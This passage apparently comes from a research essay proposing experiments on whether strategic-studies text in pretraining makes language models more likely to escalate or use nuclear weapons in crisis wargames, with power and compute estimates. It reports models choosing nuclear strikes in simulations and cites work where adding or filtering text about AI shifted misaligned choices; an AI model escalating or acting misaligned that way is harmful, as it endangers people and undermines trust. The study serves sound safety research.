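O'Brien and colleagues also doubt that filtering works as well against propensities, such as a readiness to produce toxic text, as it does against knowledge. Precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, but a model can be rude without having learned anything precise. Readiness to escalate is a propensity, so removing the canon might produce a model that can't explain escalation dominance but still launches missiles. However, Tice and colleagues reduced misaligned choices from 45 to 31 percent by filtering alone, so removing text can sometimes change a propensity.

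### From single answers to whole games

A small change in a model's chance of escalating on each turn could add up over a game. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn, and different training text lowers this to 3 percent. If the turns were independent, the chance of nuclear use over 14 turns would fall from about 51 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁴) to about 35 percent (1 − 0.97¹⁴). But turns in a crisis depend on one another. An opponent's threat could push both versions of the model into the same response, and the difference would disappear.

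*Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (Imanov, Yilmaz and Kulali, 2026) is the nearest attempt to train a model on strategic text. The preprint describes a 70-billion-parameter planning model and a smaller model for wargames. The planning model was trained on strategic studies, military doctrine, campaign histories, geopolitical analysis and declassified assessments. The preprint's main claims concern the quality of the model's plans, their consistency with doctrine and the accuracy of its forecasts. None of these measures shows whether the training made the model more likely to escalate.

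The preprint's account of the training is also hard to believe. It reports a corpus of 2 billion tokens but says the model processed 2.048 trillion, which would mean about 1,000 passes over the same text. Until someone else can examine the model, it provides little evidence for or against the corpus hypothesis.

### What more writing on restraint could do

Panda and Reddie want strategists to write more about restraint, ways out of a crisis, ending wars and tolerating defeat. The experiment with text about AI gives this proposal some support, because adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, but the amounts of text involved are less encouraging.

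If 200 strategists each published five 8,000-word articles on these subjects in a year, which would be an unusually high output, they would produce about 11 million tokens, at four tokens for every three words.

| Text added in an experiment | Amount | Time the strategists would need |
|---|---|---|
| Well-behaved AI, throughout training | 5.5 billion tokens | About 500 years |
| Well-behaved AI, near the end of training only | 500 million tokens | About 47 years |
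| Scripted Chinese news, after 6,400 articles | 6,400 documents | About 6 years |

Even these figures may be too optimistic, because the experimenters used much smaller corpora than leading developers do. If the effect depends on the text's share of the corpus, 1 percent of a 10-trillion-token corpus is 100 billion tokens, which would take the strategists more than 9,000 years to produce. The table is a better guide if the effect depends on the absolute amount of text, but Tice and colleagues leave open whether a fixed amount is enough for larger models.

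The new articles would be a negligible part of the whole corpus but a larger share of its writing on strategy. Imanov and colleagues put the strategic studies literature in their corpus at 680 million tokens. If ten years of work by the 200 strategists were added to that literature, it would make up about 14 percent of the combined total. This could matter if models draw mainly on strategic writing when they play a nuclear crisis.

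Developers could add the text far more quickly by having models write it. Tice and colleagues had Claude draw 2,671 questions from sources such as blog posts and podcasts, then had other models use them to write nearly 15 million documents. A developer could start from detailed articles about crisis settlements instead and add the resulting documents late in training. In the experiment, adding text late changed the base models more than spreading ten times as much throughout training did, and after post-training it worked nearly as well as the spread-out text.

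This suggests that strategists should worry less about how much they write than about what they describe. An article that takes a leader through the case for a limited strike, the reasons to refuse it and what the government does the next morning would be much more useful to a developer than a general appeal for restraint. Such articles would also help human leaders, as Panda and Reddie point out, whether or not any model learns from them.

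### A direct test

An experimenter could test the corpus hypothesis directly by training versions of one open model on data that differs only in its strategic text, giving them identical post-training and having them play the same crisis games. Six versions would cover the main possibilities.

| Training text | What the version is for |
|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | Baseline |
| Strategic text removed, with random web text in its place | Shows the effect of losing the canon |
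| Strategic text replaced by neutral text of equal length and difficulty | Shows whether a change comes from the subject or from losing demanding prose |
| More strategic text | Shows whether a larger dose increases escalation |
| The same amount of extra neutral text | Shows the effect of adding any text |
| The same amount of extra text on settling crises | Tests Panda and Reddie's proposal |

The neutral text could come from monetary policy or company law, where experts also argue at length about commitments and incentives. It should not include writing about wage bargaining or price wars, which would also teach the model much of Schelling's reasoning.

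Deciding what to remove would be harder. O'Brien and colleagues' stricter filter used a list of biological terms and flagged about 8 percent of pretraining documents. A similar list that included "deterrence" and "escalation" would also catch articles on criminal sentencing and customer complaints. A second filter that checks the content of flagged documents, as in their more selective version, would help. The corpus hypothesis also covers war stories, so the experimenter would eventually have to remove these too, along with much other fiction. Removing only the strategic canon would test the narrower claim that Rivera and colleagues first made.

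The games should use plain language. If the menu lists "Nuclear Posturing" and the briefing mentions resolve, the prompt reintroduces some of the language that was filtered out of the training data. Each version of the model should play half its games with a fixed goal, such as settling the dispute on its terms, and half without one, so that the experiment also tests the main factor in League and Dawson's proposed study. Post-training could hide or reverse a difference between the base models, so they should play too, choosing by the probability they give to each labeled move.

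### What each explanation predicts

| Comparison | Corpus | Post-training | Game design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic text replaced by neutral text | Less nuclear use | No change in post-trained models | No change |
| More strategic text | More nuclear use | No change in post-trained models | No change |
| More text on settling crises | Less nuclear use | No change in post-trained models | No change |
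| Base and post-trained models | Differences between corpora survive post-training | Differences between corpora disappear | Corpora make no difference at either stage |
| Fixed goal and no goal | The corpus matters in at least one kind of game | No clear prediction | Much more nuclear use with a goal, whatever the corpus |

The post-training column describes the strong version of that view. Under the milder version, the differences between corpora would shrink but not disappear. If the game triggers a tendency learned from text, only the models trained on plenty of strategic text would use nuclear weapons, and only when told to win.

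If adding more writing on deterrence had no effect, that result should be interpreted cautiously, because ordinary text might already have taught the model all it was going to learn. Adding documents about misbehaving AI raised misaligned choices by only 6 points, perhaps because the ordinary corpus already contained so much of this material. A fall in nuclear use after replacing the strategic text would be stronger evidence, provided that the model could still play the game.

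### Checking that the model can still play

Strategic text may help a model understand a crisis as well as make it more aggressive. A model trained without it might look peaceful because it misses opportunities to strike, or it might launch more often because it picks moves almost at random, as GPT-4-Base may have done. Either result would be weak evidence about the model's inclination to escalate.

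The experimenter should therefore ask every version during play which side is ahead, what a move will do, and what the opponent promised last turn. Each version should also forecast the opponent's next move, and play a game with the same rules about a subject without weapons, such as fishing rights. If the version trained without strategic text does about as well as the others on all three tests, poor play is an unlikely explanation for its restraint. General tests of ability are worth running but aren't enough, since a model could still do arithmetic but no longer be able to follow a bluff.

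Researchers could also give the filtered model a short, neutral explanation of deterrence before the game. If it then used nuclear weapons as often as the baseline model, it had probably lacked knowledge that a prompt can supply. If it applied the explanation correctly but still used them less often, removing the text had more likely changed its preferences. The baseline model would need the same explanation, because any text about nuclear threats might make a strike more likely.

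### How many games and how many models

Suppose the baseline uses nuclear weapons in 50 percent of games and replacing the strategic text reduces this to 35 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the experimenter needs approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

games per version, where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5 percent risk and the 80 percent chance. With p₁ = 0.50 and p₂ = 0.35, this gives 7.84 × 0.4775 / 0.0225, or about 167. A slightly more exact formula gives 170.

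Payne's whole tournament had 21 games, and Rivera and colleagues ran ten simulations for each model and scenario. With ten games per version, a standard significance test would fail to detect even a fall from 50 percent to zero more than a third of the time.

The game should also produce nuclear use in about half of baseline games, because a rate as high as the one in Payne's tournament would leave almost no room to see an increase. Showing that the corpus matters more when there is a goal requires even more games. If replacement lowers nuclear use from 50 to 35 percent with a goal and leaves it at 5 percent without one, the experimenter needs about 200 games in each of the four conditions.

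Those calculations treat the trained models as fixed, but two training runs on the same text can produce somewhat different models. Playing more games with one model measures that model more precisely but doesn't show what another run would have produced. League and Dawson liken repeatedly playing a biased model to reweighing a steak with the butcher's thumb on the scale.

Let k be the number of training runs per version, m the number of games per run, and τ the standard deviation of the true rate of nuclear use between runs. The standard error of the difference between two versions is the square root of

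2τ²/k + [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (km)

More games shrink only the second term. Nobody knows τ for crisis games, so the following figures assume 8 percentage points.

| Training runs per version | Games per run | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 | 12.5 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 11.3 points |
| 7 | 25 | 6.8 points |
| 7 | 170 | 4.7 points |

With one run per version, a gap of 15 points could easily be luck, even after 10,000 games. Seven runs of 170 games each would detect a real gap of that size with slightly more than 80 percent power. Fewer runs would be enough if training varies less from run to run than this estimate assumes. Tice and colleagues cite research that found training surprisingly stable between runs, but they could not afford to check this for their own models.

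Each of their runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a chip widely used to train AI, so seven runs each of the baseline and the version with replaced text would take about 280,000 hours. Models of that size would probably be too weak for a long crisis game. Training 14 models with 32 billion parameters each on the same amount of text would take about 1.3 million hours.

Adding text takes much less computing time because the experimenter can start from a finished base model. Tice and colleagues obtained large effects with 1 billion tokens of extra pretraining, half of it synthetic. At their rate per token, this would take about 170 hours for a model with 32 billion parameters. Seven runs each with strategic, neutral and crisis-settlement text would take about 3,600 hours, and post-training would take even more. A university group with a modest grant might manage that. The runs would show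 whether adding such text can change a model's moves in a crisis. Only the longer runs, which leave out strategic text from the start, could show whether the ordinary corpus already does so.
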